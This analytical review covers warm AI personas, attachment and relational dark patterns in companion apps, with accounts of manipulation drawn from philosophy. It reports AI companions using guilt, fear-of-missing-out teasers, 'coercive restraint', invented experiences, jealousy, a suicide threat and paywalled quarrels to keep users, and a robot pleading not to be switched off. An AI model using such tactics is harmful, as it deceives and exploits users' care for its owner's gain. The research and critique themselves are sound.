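Kirk and colleagues fixed how long people talked each day, whereas real users decide for themselves and some talk for hours. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary use. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. They then measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

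The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, regardless of assigned condition. This second finding attracts more attention, but it is a correlation, because the trial did not randomise how long people talked to the chatbot. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have used the chatbot more, or a bad month may have caused both.

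The absence of an effect from the engaging voice is also consistent with the UK results. Fang and colleagues had about 330 people for each way of communicating, while the UK trial had about 800 people with warm variants and 800 with cold ones. The contrast was probably smaller too, because the lively and neutral voices both belonged to a helpful assistant, whereas the UK team made some variants actively distant. Neither trial detected any effect of the persona on wellbeing over four weeks. Neither randomly assigned a group to go without AI for the month, so they can't show whether heavy use does harm. To test that, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use. They could hardly assign people to hours a day of something they suspect is harmful, but they could ask randomly chosen heavy users to cut down.

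### The caregiving hypothesis

De Freitas proposes that companion apps work through what users feel they should give a persona, as well as what they get from it. An AI companion that talks about its own loneliness could trigger the caregiving motive in someone who had only come for comfort. For that user, leaving would then mean both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need them.

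De Freitas sets out two predictions that would test this theory. First, experiments that strengthen attachment, for instance through repeated conversations or mutual self-disclosure, should make a persona's displays of distress more effective at keeping people in the conversation. Second, if companions displace human company, feelings of guilt and responsibility towards the AI should explain part of the displacement, even after researchers account for the user's own need for comfort. De Freitas suggests that users have given the AI some of the care they would otherwise have given to others, whereas the usual explanation is that satisfied users need other people less. He expects adolescents to be especially susceptible, along with older people who have lost relatives or pets and so have fewer others to look after.

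His direct evidence is that companion apps that make users feel guilty for leaving keep them longer, as experiments on manipulative farewells have found. That is consistent with the theory, but curiosity, politeness or annoyance could also keep a person typing. The UK trials can't settle this because participants were asked about sadness, closeness and reliance, but not guilt or responsibility. Participants who said goodbye before the server was shut down may have missed the AI, felt sorry for it, or just been polite.

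De Freitas also says that AI companions "uniquely" engage the caregiving motive. His own comparison table lists both pets and people as eliciting care, which suggests a narrower claim, that companions differ in this respect from celebrities and treasured objects. Unlike with a pet, though, a company decides when an AI companion will express sadness.

### Does liking bring compliance?

Many deployers care more about whether users follow a persona's suggestions than about whether they are fond of it. Most experiments on whether fondness makes users more compliant have been short, and they provide little evidence that it does.

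Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK to decide on the budget of a fictional city that faced flooding. Participants first read advice from a panel of experts to set money aside for risks, then talked to an AI assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated. The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, but it varied in whether it was warm and whether it explained things through the participant's own job or hobbies.

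Warmth did not raise trust in the assistant. The neutral, untailored version reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth and tailoring each weakened this effect by about seven points on a 100-point scale when used alone, but a version with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. All versions had a large influence on decisions, and the assistant's manner made almost no difference. With each version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had at first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

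"Warmth" in this experiment meant a greeting, praise for the question and some emojis, which is very different from a persona that someone has confided in for a month. Participants already rated the neutral assistant above the midpoint for warmth, which left limited room for an increase. Yazan and colleagues suggest that flattery and tailoring may have looked like salesmanship. The experiment is good evidence that superficial friendliness does not make an assistant more persuasive, but it provides little evidence about attachment, which had no time to form.

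*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an earlier experiment by the same team, in which 199 people answered six difficult factual questions with help from a warm or a neutral chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants were free to look things up. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high if it was warm (p = .030). Across all answers, the difference in agreement was not significant (p = .077), and warmth had no detectable effect on how often people checked. One positive result among several tests could be due to chance. If it is real, warmth sways people when they are unsure, and that is when it matters most whether a deployer's influence is deserved.

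Charitable giving is a more concrete measure. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat for three minutes with one of eight personas that appealed for an invented wildlife charity, then decide how much of a notional €10 to give. The persona made no significant difference to donations (p = .07). Participants found pessimistic personas less trustworthy and less competent than optimistic ones, but if anything gave slightly more after talking to them.

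In the same experiment, people who felt closer to the AI gave more, about €1 for each additional point on the closeness scale. This does not prove that closeness increased donations, because Genç and colleagues did not assign closeness at random and asked about it after the donation. Generous people may warm to everyone, and people who have just given money have a reason to think well of whoever asked for it.

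Two other experiments suggest that what an AI says matters more than its personality. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with an AI that was extroverted or introverted and argued for or against. People found the AI more trustworthy, more persuasive and even warmer when it shared their opinion. Matching its personality to theirs had little or no effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared human canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The share of people who donated was six percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave also gave more. This shows that an AI can move people to act without being set up as their friend. It doesn't isolate the facts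 as the cause, because people rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about.

In 2007, Bartneck and colleagues reported that people hesitated about three times as long before switching off an intelligent, agreeable robot as before switching off one that was neither. In 2018, Horstmann and colleagues had a small humanoid robot beg some participants not to switch it off, saying it was afraid of the dark. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left it on. The robot had earlier chatted sociably with some participants and kept to its task with others. The people who hesitated longest had met the businesslike version and then heard it beg. The researchers suspected that the sudden emotion clashed with people's earlier impression of the robot.

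A robot's plea can evidently change people's behaviour after they have spent only a few minutes with it, even if it has not been very friendly. This fits the idea that people want to care for something that seems to need help, although surprise and doubt about what the experimenter wanted would also explain some of the hesitation. Participants also lost nothing by leaving the robot on, whereas the bomb-disposal crews had real reasons to send their robots into danger and said they did so.

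### The deployer goals that warmth can serve

None of these trials directly supports using a warm persona to get soldiers to look after their equipment. The switch-off experiments suggest that people will protect a machine that appeals to them, but protecting a machine is different from cleaning it. That protectiveness could be a disadvantage if crews must be ready to lose the robot.

The health service with a medication coach has slightly more evidence to go on. In the UK trial, people with a warm variant were slightly more likely to wish they could discuss their problems with it between sessions, or to report having used its information or acted on its advice. But the difference was under three points, and the measure combines wanting to talk with following advice. Kirk and colleagues also asked participants each week to consider giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, and plan to publish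 those results separately. Those results should show whether a month of warmth makes people more compliant, which a three-minute experiment cannot. A health service could test whether warmth gets people to take their pills by running its own trial with pharmacy records. Until then, it has better grounds for using a coach that explains clearly what the medicine does than one that asks about the patient's family.

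Warmth increases disclosure slightly. Participants were comfortable sharing personal thoughts with every variant, scoring 68 out of 100 on average, and warmth added 2.5 points. Steering the conversation to emotional topics added 6.7, and the gap more than doubled over the month. A deployer that wants people to open up will therefore achieve more by asking personal questions than by refining the persona, and people are willing to answer whether or not the deployer deserves their trust.

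The evidence best fits the goal of a companion app company, which needs its customers to want more companionship. A moderately warm persona makes people enjoy the conversations more, feel sadder when they end and intend to seek more AI companionship. It can make them want more without being any more helpful or leaving them any better off. However, the trials measured whether people wanted to return, not whether they would spend their own time and money to do so. The researchers paid participants to come back every day, and people with cold variants dropped out no more often than people with warm ones.

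## Dark patterns that work through relationships

Some companion apps try to keep users by making it uncomfortable to leave. Designers call this a dark pattern, a design that steers users towards what benefits the designer at the expense of the users' welfare or choice.

### From buttons to conversation

Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" for websites that trick people into doing things they would not otherwise do. A shop might add extras to a customer's basket without asking, or show a countdown timer to hurry a purchase. Most of these tricks rely on haste or inattention, but confirm-shaming also works on people who read carefully. For example, the button for refusing a discount might be labelled "No, I like paying full price", so anyone who refuses has to say something foolish about themselves.

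*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, defines these patterns (relational dark patterns, for short) as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own. The paper treats confirm-shaming as an early example, along with apps in which an on-screen character urges the user to do something. People tend to confide in someone who has confided in them, make up after a quarrel and comfort someone who seems hurt. They can't easily switch these habits off, because they rely on them to make and keep friends.

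An appeal to such habits is not always a dark pattern. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) describes the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996 containing a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults grew very attached to it, but the maker had already sold the toy and earned little or nothing more when owners kept feeding the creature. A companion app that sells subscriptions or advertising, however, can earn money each time its user gives in to a similar appeal.

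Conversation also makes these patterns harder to inspect, because a chatbot writes a new reply each time and can draw on what the user has told it, whereas a confirm-shaming button shows everyone the same words. Warning people that they are talking to a machine may not help much. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, told Karpas that almost all users already know this.

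### What happens when users say goodbye

The most detailed evidence concerns the moment when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". These expressions appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot (an early chatbot), 12% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish (a wellness companion), and 12% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness.

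Most conversations therefore end without a goodbye. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, appearing in over half of some of the longest. Part of this increase may be an artefact, since the researchers searched whole conversations and a longer one has more chances to contain a matching word. If the pattern is real, the most involved users are also the most likely to say they are leaving, which gives an app the chance to respond.

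The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had a language model, GPT-4o, play the user for four exchanges, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app. Because the users were simulated and the chats were short, the audit shows how the apps respond to near-strangers, not how they treat someone after a year. Two of the researchers read every reply and judged whether it was emotionally manipulative. They agreed on nearly every reply, although philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative.

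Manipulative replies followed 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The rate across these five apps was 37.4% (374 of 1,000 farewells). The first version of the paper reported 43%, which may have left out Chai, since the other four apps average 43%. The 37.4% excludes Flourish, which gave no manipulative replies to its 200 farewells. Flourish focuses on mental health, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. One app isn't enough to tell which of these differences matters, but Flourish does show that a companion app can respond to farewells without manipulating users.

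De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The table gives an example of each and its share of the 374 replies. These shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The last two columns, from two of the later experiments, show the average number of messages people sent after the reply and how inclined people were, on a 100-point scale, to stop using an app that sent it.

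| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages after goodbye | Intent to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
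| Coercive restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had not said it | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 46 |

The most common tactic, suggesting that the user is leaving too soon, is also the mildest. Friends say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness, and some readers will not consider it manipulation. Excluding the replies that used only this tactic would lower the overall rate from 37% to about a quarter.

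### Why people stayed

In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to pick and send a farewell message. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics, chosen at random, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. Fear of missing out had the largest effect, raising the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.60, which is the source of the widely quoted increase of "up to 14×". The time people stayed rose from 16 seconds to 98. The comparison favours this tactic, because someone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to reply, whereas "Goodbye and take care" leaves nothing to reply to. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, rather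 than for reasons of their own.

Participants also rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Statistical analysis linked curiosity to the extra engagement that fear of missing out produced. Anger helped explain why all five tactics produced more messages and more words, but not why people stayed longer, which suggests that angry participants sent short, sharp answers. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. Participants reported these feelings after the conversation had ended, so the analyses support the explanation but do not prove it.

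Guilt explained none of the effect either. De Freitas and colleagues had expected the tactics to work mainly through curiosity, and doubted that a single short chat would produce much guilt. Guilt has a larger role in the caregiving hypothesis, which De Freitas proposed in a separate paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Emotional neglect, the tactic that appealed most directly to guilt, produced the fewest extra messages. The experiment provides no evidence that people stayed because they felt they owed the companion something, but it does not refute the hypothesis, which predicts stronger effects on people who are already attached.

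Politeness may have played a larger part. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. In 43% of them the person replied courteously, and in 75% the person repeated that they were leaving. After Jessie figuratively grabbed one person by the arm, that person suggested talking again after eight that evening. Others were less gentle, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

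A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether a teaser that plays on the fear of missing out is more effective after a longer conversation, and found no difference between five minutes and fifteen. People who saw the teaser were more curious than those who saw a neutral goodbye, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing the conversation more than the others did.

The most effective tactic in the study therefore relies least on a relationship. Television cliffhangers use curiosity in much the same way, and they work without making viewers feel loved. The pleas that do rely on a relationship had smaller effects, although emotional neglect still quadrupled the number of messages. Spending ten more minutes with an unfamiliar companion is a weak test of attachment. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might respond very differently to "I need you", but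 no experiment has yet tested this.

### The cost to the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange between a user and a companion from an invented company, then rated the company. The two harshest tactics did it serious damage. Intent to stop using the app rose from 46 points after a neutral goodbye to 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after coercive restraint. People were also readier to warn others about the app, and agreement that the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 points to 37 after coercive restraint. (The three experiments analysed 3,458 people in all, which the paper's summary rounds to 3,300. The samples for the last two were nationally representative of US adults.)

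Appeals to fear of missing out had no detectable negative effect on any of these measures. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. In the experiment, though, participants rated the teaser as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but didn't hold it against the company. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a talk on the same research, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive manipulative intent, so learning to recognize the tactic may help users.

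These results give companies little reason to stop on their own. A company that tracked both session length and complaints would probably drop the tactics that users resent, such as a companion grabbing them by the arm, and keep the one that holds them longest, in which the companion always has one more thing to say. However, the participants judged a single written exchange, and a user who had seen the same teaser every night for a month might be less forgiving.

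### Young adults and their AI partners

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, published in September 2026, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats in response to diary prompts, such as one about a bedtime conversation. Six of the 16 had their relationship with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, so the findings extend beyond apps that sell romance.

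Chen and Hiniker describe three families of behaviour. In the first, which they call manufacturing intimacy, the companion speeds up the relationship, agrees with the user and claims to share the user's world. One woman asked Claude for an essay, which ended by thanking "my human partner". She asked what that meant, and a romance began. Another woman sent her companion a photograph from a trip because she felt lonely. It recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant and later said it had eaten there with colleagues. She knew this was invented, but it still made her feel less alone.

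The second family of dark patterns fosters co-dependency. Companions asked for care, promised always to be there and ended almost every message with a question. When one man complained that he was tired of studying, his companion said this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He then tried to reassure it. Hiniker and colleagues quote a user whose companion would suddenly beg her not to abandon it. She sometimes pressed the button for a different reply, but then felt bad, as if she had ignored what the companion said.

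The third is violating boundaries, which covers jealousy, unwanted sexual talk and manufactured quarrels. One woman's companion would get angry and block her. She used up her free messages trying to win it back, then had to pay for more. Another woman's companion threatened to kill itself when she tried to end the relationship, which frightened her so much that she is now wary of trying another companion.

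The quarrel that ended at a paywall closely fits the definition of a relational dark pattern, because the company made money from the woman's attempt to repair a relationship. Many other examples are less clear, because some participants valued behaviour that troubled others. One man chose an app because it would produce explicit images. Another participant, who is autistic, thought it was worth spending $40 on a companion that claimed to be autistic too and to have had a family who disliked it.

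The study had 16 participants, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, so it can't show how common any of this is. Participants also chose which parts of their chats to share. The study's main contribution is describing patterns that develop over weeks or months, which an audit of four exchanges would miss.

### Audits and taxonomies

Apps that use relational dark patterns usually use more ordinary ones too. Rauh and colleagues examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi by following a script on factory-reset phones. One researcher signed up to each app, explored it without paying, then bought a subscription and cancelled it. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it would send. Team members then annotated the recordings.

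All five apps had substantial dark patterns that encouraged spending or longer use. In the flow of information alone, the annotators counted 87 cases where an app misled users or delayed telling them something they needed to know. The total depends partly on how many screens an app has, so it is a poor measure of harm. But the evaluation does show what users encounter around their conversations. Linky, for example, combines AI characters with daily tasks and slot-machine games, and new users receive unprompted messages from strangers who may be people or AI.

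For the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) collected dark patterns from earlier research on websites, games, robots and other technology, and kept the 37 that could apply to chatbots. They sorted these into five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading users, prolonging engagement, simulating a social or emotional connection, and pressing users to spend. Because the list comes from earlier research, it doesn't show how often chatbots use these patterns. They found no evidence that any company targets users when they are vulnerable, which is one of the most worrying patterns.

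Their examples show how a relationship can make an ordinary sales trick more powerful. Replika sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that required a paid subscription to view. When the user couldn't open them, the companion wrote, "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together". Blurred photographs from a shop would just be annoying, but this message presented the subscription as a goal the user and the companion shared.

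General-purpose assistants also use dark patterns. ChatGPT has ended answers with teasers that offer to reveal something if the user continues, much like the most effective farewell in the experiments. Its reminder to take a break shows "keep chatting" as a large black button and the option to leave as small text that reads "This was helpful".

The taxonomy's breadth is also a weakness. It includes hallucinations, false statements made with confidence, although these often embarrass the company and don't obviously benefit it. It also includes "playacting", which covers any pretence of feelings, memories or a past. Joshi and colleagues accept that many chatbot interactions would count as playacting and that some users want it. If every warm persona is a dark pattern, the term can't be used to decide which ones are acceptable.

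### Does the company have to intend it?

The term "dark pattern" originally referred to designs intended to trick people. It was reasonable to assume intent on a website, because somebody had to write the words on the button. But a chatbot can produce a manipulative sentence that nobody at the company has read. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the manipulative farewells arise, or whether the apps' designers know how common they are.

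A company might instruct its model to keep users talking, but the same behaviour could develop without that instruction if the company keeps whichever version of the model produces the longest sessions. A version that answers some goodbyes with a teaser would have an advantage. In the first farewell experiment, fewer than 200 people per tactic were enough to detect the difference, and a popular app could test thousands of users in a day. After several rounds of testing, the model could become very good at delaying goodbyes.

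Imitation is another possible source, because the human writing that models learn from includes many scenes of lovers begging each other to stay. The stage direction "Grabs you by the arm" reads like online role-play. The companion that threatened suicide was a character that another user had based on a mentally ill character in a book, so the threat may have been a faithful portrayal. Users also create many of the characters on platforms such as PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, where the audit's researchers picked popular characters at random.

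The audit therefore gives weaker evidence of intent than De Freitas and colleagues suggest in concluding that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells. Commercial incentives don't fully explain the results either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed advertisements and sold premium extras, but Chai's rate was less than a quarter of the other two's. Still, the differences between apps show that companies have some control over the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that even when a particular reply comes from the model and not from a designer's decision, differences between platforms suggest that design choices lie behind it.

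Some researchers define dark patterns without reference to intent. Rauh and colleagues adopt a definition from Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, who include any interface that alters people's choices or the information they receive in a way that benefits the designer at the user's expense, "regardless of designer intent". Joshi and colleagues also judge patterns from the user's perspective, though they note that legal definitions tend to be narrower. Hiniker and colleagues are less clear, writing that a pattern exploits relationships "so that" the user serves the product, which could mean either a purpose or a result. Their examples include Claude thanking its "human partner", which looks more like an accident than a deliberate attempt to start a romantic relationship.

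There are good reasons to ignore a company's intent when deciding whether its product contains a dark pattern. A user who stays up too late with the product loses the same sleep whether or not the company intended it. Outsiders can count manipulative replies but can rarely tell what the company intended. A definition that required intent would also give companies a reason not to check whether their products manipulate users.

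How much blame a company deserves still depends partly on its intent and knowledge. A clingy character that a company fixes on discovery was a mistake, but keeping it because sessions are longer is engineering attachment. Any deployer could check its own product before each update by running the same test as the audit, which needed only a few short exchanges and a stock goodbye, repeated 200 times. The five companies whose apps did badly have been able to read the results since 2025.

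### The three invented cases

Subscription companions come closest to a relational dark pattern, but whether they are one depends on when the persona expresses affection. Users who open the app and read that the persona missed them are getting what they signed up for. The same message sent as a notification after a day's absence is meant to bring them back. If the persona pleads with a user who is trying to cancel, the plea uses the user's concern for the persona to protect the company's income, against a decision the user has already made. That meets the definition of a dark pattern whether a designer wrote the plea or the model generated it.

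The medication coach also works through a relationship, since patients may take a pill partly to please it. When the pill is good for them, they are acting in their own interests and the coach is not a dark pattern. A patient might also hide bad side effects to avoid disappointing the coach. This harms the patient, but the health service gains nothing from it, so the definition still doesn't apply. It would apply if the drug's manufacturer ran the coach and earned money from every patient who stayed on the drug when they should have stopped, even if the coach said exactly the same things.

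Hiniker and colleagues propose that designers encourage attachment only when it serves a specific, clearly stated goal of the user's. The health service's coach could meet this standard if it told patients what the warmth was for. The subscription company could argue that affection is itself the user's goal. That argument would fairly defend an affectionate conversation, but not a plea at the cancellation screen.

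The army's robot is the hardest case to classify. If crews clean and charge it more carefully because they like it, both they and the army benefit, and there is no dark pattern. If their affection makes them reluctant to send it towards a bomb, they are more likely to be killed and the army loses the use of its robot. This would not be a dark pattern even under a definition that ignores intent, because nobody gains.

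## When charm becomes manipulation

A dark pattern benefits a company at the user's expense, but people sometimes manipulate someone for that person's own good. A medication coach could therefore manipulate patients without being a dark pattern. Whether it does depends on what counts as manipulation.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has run out of good reasons and won't use force, so he considers ten other tactics. The first is to charm her into wanting to please him. Others include making her feel guilty, nagging her, and threatening to end their friendship. Most people would call at least some of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common. Charm is one of the least clear cases, since people charm each other at job interviews and on first dates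 without obviously doing anything wrong.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what distinguishes manipulation from both.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator affects someone's decision without that person's awareness, or in a way that undermines assumptions people can usually rely on. In their example, smokers may not know the psychology behind the frightening pictures on cigarette packets, but they correctly assume that health officials want to put them off smoking. If the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the influence would be hidden. On this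 account, people who discover they were manipulated feel like puppets because they thought they were acting on their own reasons.

An open guilt trip is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) borrows an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice's father doesn't want her to visit New York, so he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. Janice feels guilty and cancels, though she may see what he is doing. Susser and colleagues deny that such cases are manipulation. They argue that a person who recognises a guilt trip and gives in either could not resist, which makes it coercion, or acted on a bad reason. But "coercion" seems too strong for Janice, who could have gone. Klenk also objects that, on their view, an attempt stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it, which could encourage governments to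 educate victims instead of restraining manipulators.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to give someone faulty beliefs, desires or emotions. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant, desires match what people think they have reason to do, and emotions suit the situation. An influencer acts manipulatively by trying to move someone away from these ideals as the influencer understands them. Describing starving children vividly, to make a listener as sad as the speaker thinks the facts warrant, is not manipulation. Sulking can be manipulative, as when Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant and Hansel, who chose last time, sulks so that Gretel will give his wishes more weight than he knows they deserve.

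Noggle's account has trouble with plain pressure, because a parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. In later work, Noggle treats giving in against one's better judgement as a mistake in itself. Sincere advertisers pose a different difficulty, because someone who truly believes that a car will make its buyer young and attractive is not acting manipulatively on this account, however misleading the advertisement. Noggle accepts this result and says that such an advertiser may still be doing something wrong.

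A third group of accounts focuses on **reason**. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. A stricter test, which required influence to bypass reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, would be too narrow because it would exclude all of Irving's tactics. On Sunstein's test, manipulation comes in degrees, and much depends on what counts as sufficient. Dressing up for a date is a possible counterexample, because one evening's clothes provide little evidence of what someone is like, yet few people would call it manipulation.

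Sunstein mentions another difficulty in a footnote. Some judgements, such as attraction to a food or a person, are properly immediate. A friend who changed such an attraction with a vivid picture might be manipulating someone, even though the judgement didn't call for deliberation. Fondness for a persona is similar, since people don't normally reason their way into it. Sunstein's test is therefore easier to apply to what a persona later gets users to do, such as renew a subscription, than to the attachment itself.

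For Klenk, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. Klenk first called this carelessness, but switched to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because many manipulators plan with great care. On this view, even a politician who uses sound arguments is manipulating voters if she uses them only because they work. The definition may seem too broad, since it also covers a parent who sings to a toddler to get its shoes on, which doesn't reveal any reason to wear shoes. Klenk accepts that parents of young children often manipulate them, and suspects that this is often permissible.

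### The argument against engineered attachment

These accounts make it possible to state the case against engineered attachment as an argument with four premises:

1. The persona signals that it cares about the user or needs the user.
2. Nothing in the system answers to the signal in the way the user takes it to.
3. The deployer relies on the signal to move the user towards the deployer goal.
4. Influence of this kind is manipulative, and wrong unless something justifies it.

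If all four are true, engineered attachment that works through such signals is wrong unless something justifies it. The argument doesn't apply to attachment that grows out of familiarity alone, as it may have for some of the bomb-disposal crews.

### Signals of care and need

Few people would infer a feeling from ordinary politeness, such as an assistant writing "take your time". But an assistant that writes "I've been thinking about you" claims to care about the user, and one that writes "I need you" claims a need that the user could meet. A design can also suggest need indirectly. Leibo and colleagues note that giving an AI humanlike limitations, such as having to "rest", may appeal to the motives that lead people to protect children.

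The subscription companion clearly sends such signals, because it tells users it missed them. The medication coach does so to some extent when it sounds pleased that someone took a pill. A robot with only a name and a friendly voice hardly does so, but it would if it said it was afraid of the bomb.

People who read "I missed you" normally assume that the speaker felt their absence and is saying so for that reason. But nobody has established whether AI systems feel anything. No agreed test shows, for example, whether a feeling lies behind the joy that Anthropic's models express. A defender of companion apps can fairly reply that critics don't know that the persona's expressions have no feeling behind them.

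This defence applies to fewer claims than it appears to. In an ordinary chatbot, the model does not process a conversation between messages, so it could not have missed the user in the meantime. A companion's claim to have eaten at a restaurant with colleagues is false whether or not the companion has feelings. Users may also be wrong about why the persona says these things. If a company has its persona tell every subscriber "I missed you" after a day away, the words are not evidence of a feeling, even if the system has feelings, because the persona would have said them anyway.

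Leibo and colleagues would set aside the question of what an AI really is and treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign for practical purposes. They warn that designers can make an AI imitate a person so well that users feel obligated to it, which leaves them open to exploitation. Their approach lets regulators act before anyone settles whether machines are conscious. Many users would still want to know whether the AI really misses them when they are away, and might feel differently about the relationship if it did not.

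The deployer's own beliefs matter on Noggle's account. If a company thinks its system feels nothing but has it say "I missed you" so that users will believe it has feelings, the company is trying to give them a belief it considers false. A founder who thinks the companion has feelings is not doing this, even if the founder is mistaken. Klenk's account best fits a company that has no opinion on the question and doesn't need one as long as the message works.

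The premise fails for users who treat the persona's affection as a game, because they don't take "I missed you" as a report of a feeling. Most users know they are talking to an AI, but whether that knowledge removes the wrong is partly a question of consent, which the next section discusses.

### What the deployer relies on

A deployer can send a signal, such as affection, without relying on it. For example, a tax-filing service might use a model that happens to sound fond of people, but gain nothing from that fondness. One test of reliance is whether the deployer would drop the signal if it stopped serving the deployer's goal.

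The trials provide little evidence that warmth makes people follow advice, so a health service could be relying on warmth that has no effect. By Susser and colleagues' definition, that service would not have manipulated anyone, because they use "manipulate", like "deceive", only for attempts that succeed. They therefore have a separate term, "manipulative practices", for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. For Noggle, the attempt is enough, just as a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it.

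Reliance is also harder to establish when nobody chose the persona's words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that comes to influence users in ways that look manipulative because it keeps whatever increases engagement. Susser and colleagues and Noggle both require intent, so on their accounts the algorithm is not a manipulator. Klenk looks at function instead, and a subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking users in, whatever its designers intended. The encyclopedia also discusses the option of calling the system manipulative if its designers did not take enough care to prevent such influences.

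This problem is smaller for engineered attachment, because a deployer that knowingly lets a design produce attachment has made a choice, even if a model wrote the sentences.

### From manipulation to wrongdoing

A persona's appeal to care or need fits several accounts of manipulation well. A friend's need for company is a good reason to stay with her. A persona that claims to need company seems to give the user the same reason, but the reason doesn't exist if nothing in the system has that need. Claudia Mills, quoted in the encyclopedia, describes manipulation as offering people bad reasons disguised as good ones. Massimo Renzo adds that manipulators leave a person's ability to respond to reasons intact and exploit it for their own ends. A companion's plea exploits people's willingness to respond to need, so it presumably works best on the kindest users.

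Showing that such influence is wrong takes a further argument, because few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. If Tonya were a terrorist who had hidden a bomb, hardly anyone would blame Irving for tricking her into revealing where it was. Marcia Baron defends a presumption against manipulation that other considerations can cancel or outweigh. A footballer who tricks the goalkeeper into diving the wrong way does nothing wrong, because the game cancels the presumption. If Irving manipulates Tonya into staying away from an abusive partner, the benefit may outweigh the wrong, but helping her another way would still have been better. Whether the deployer's goal can justify manipulation depends largely on whose interests the goal serves.

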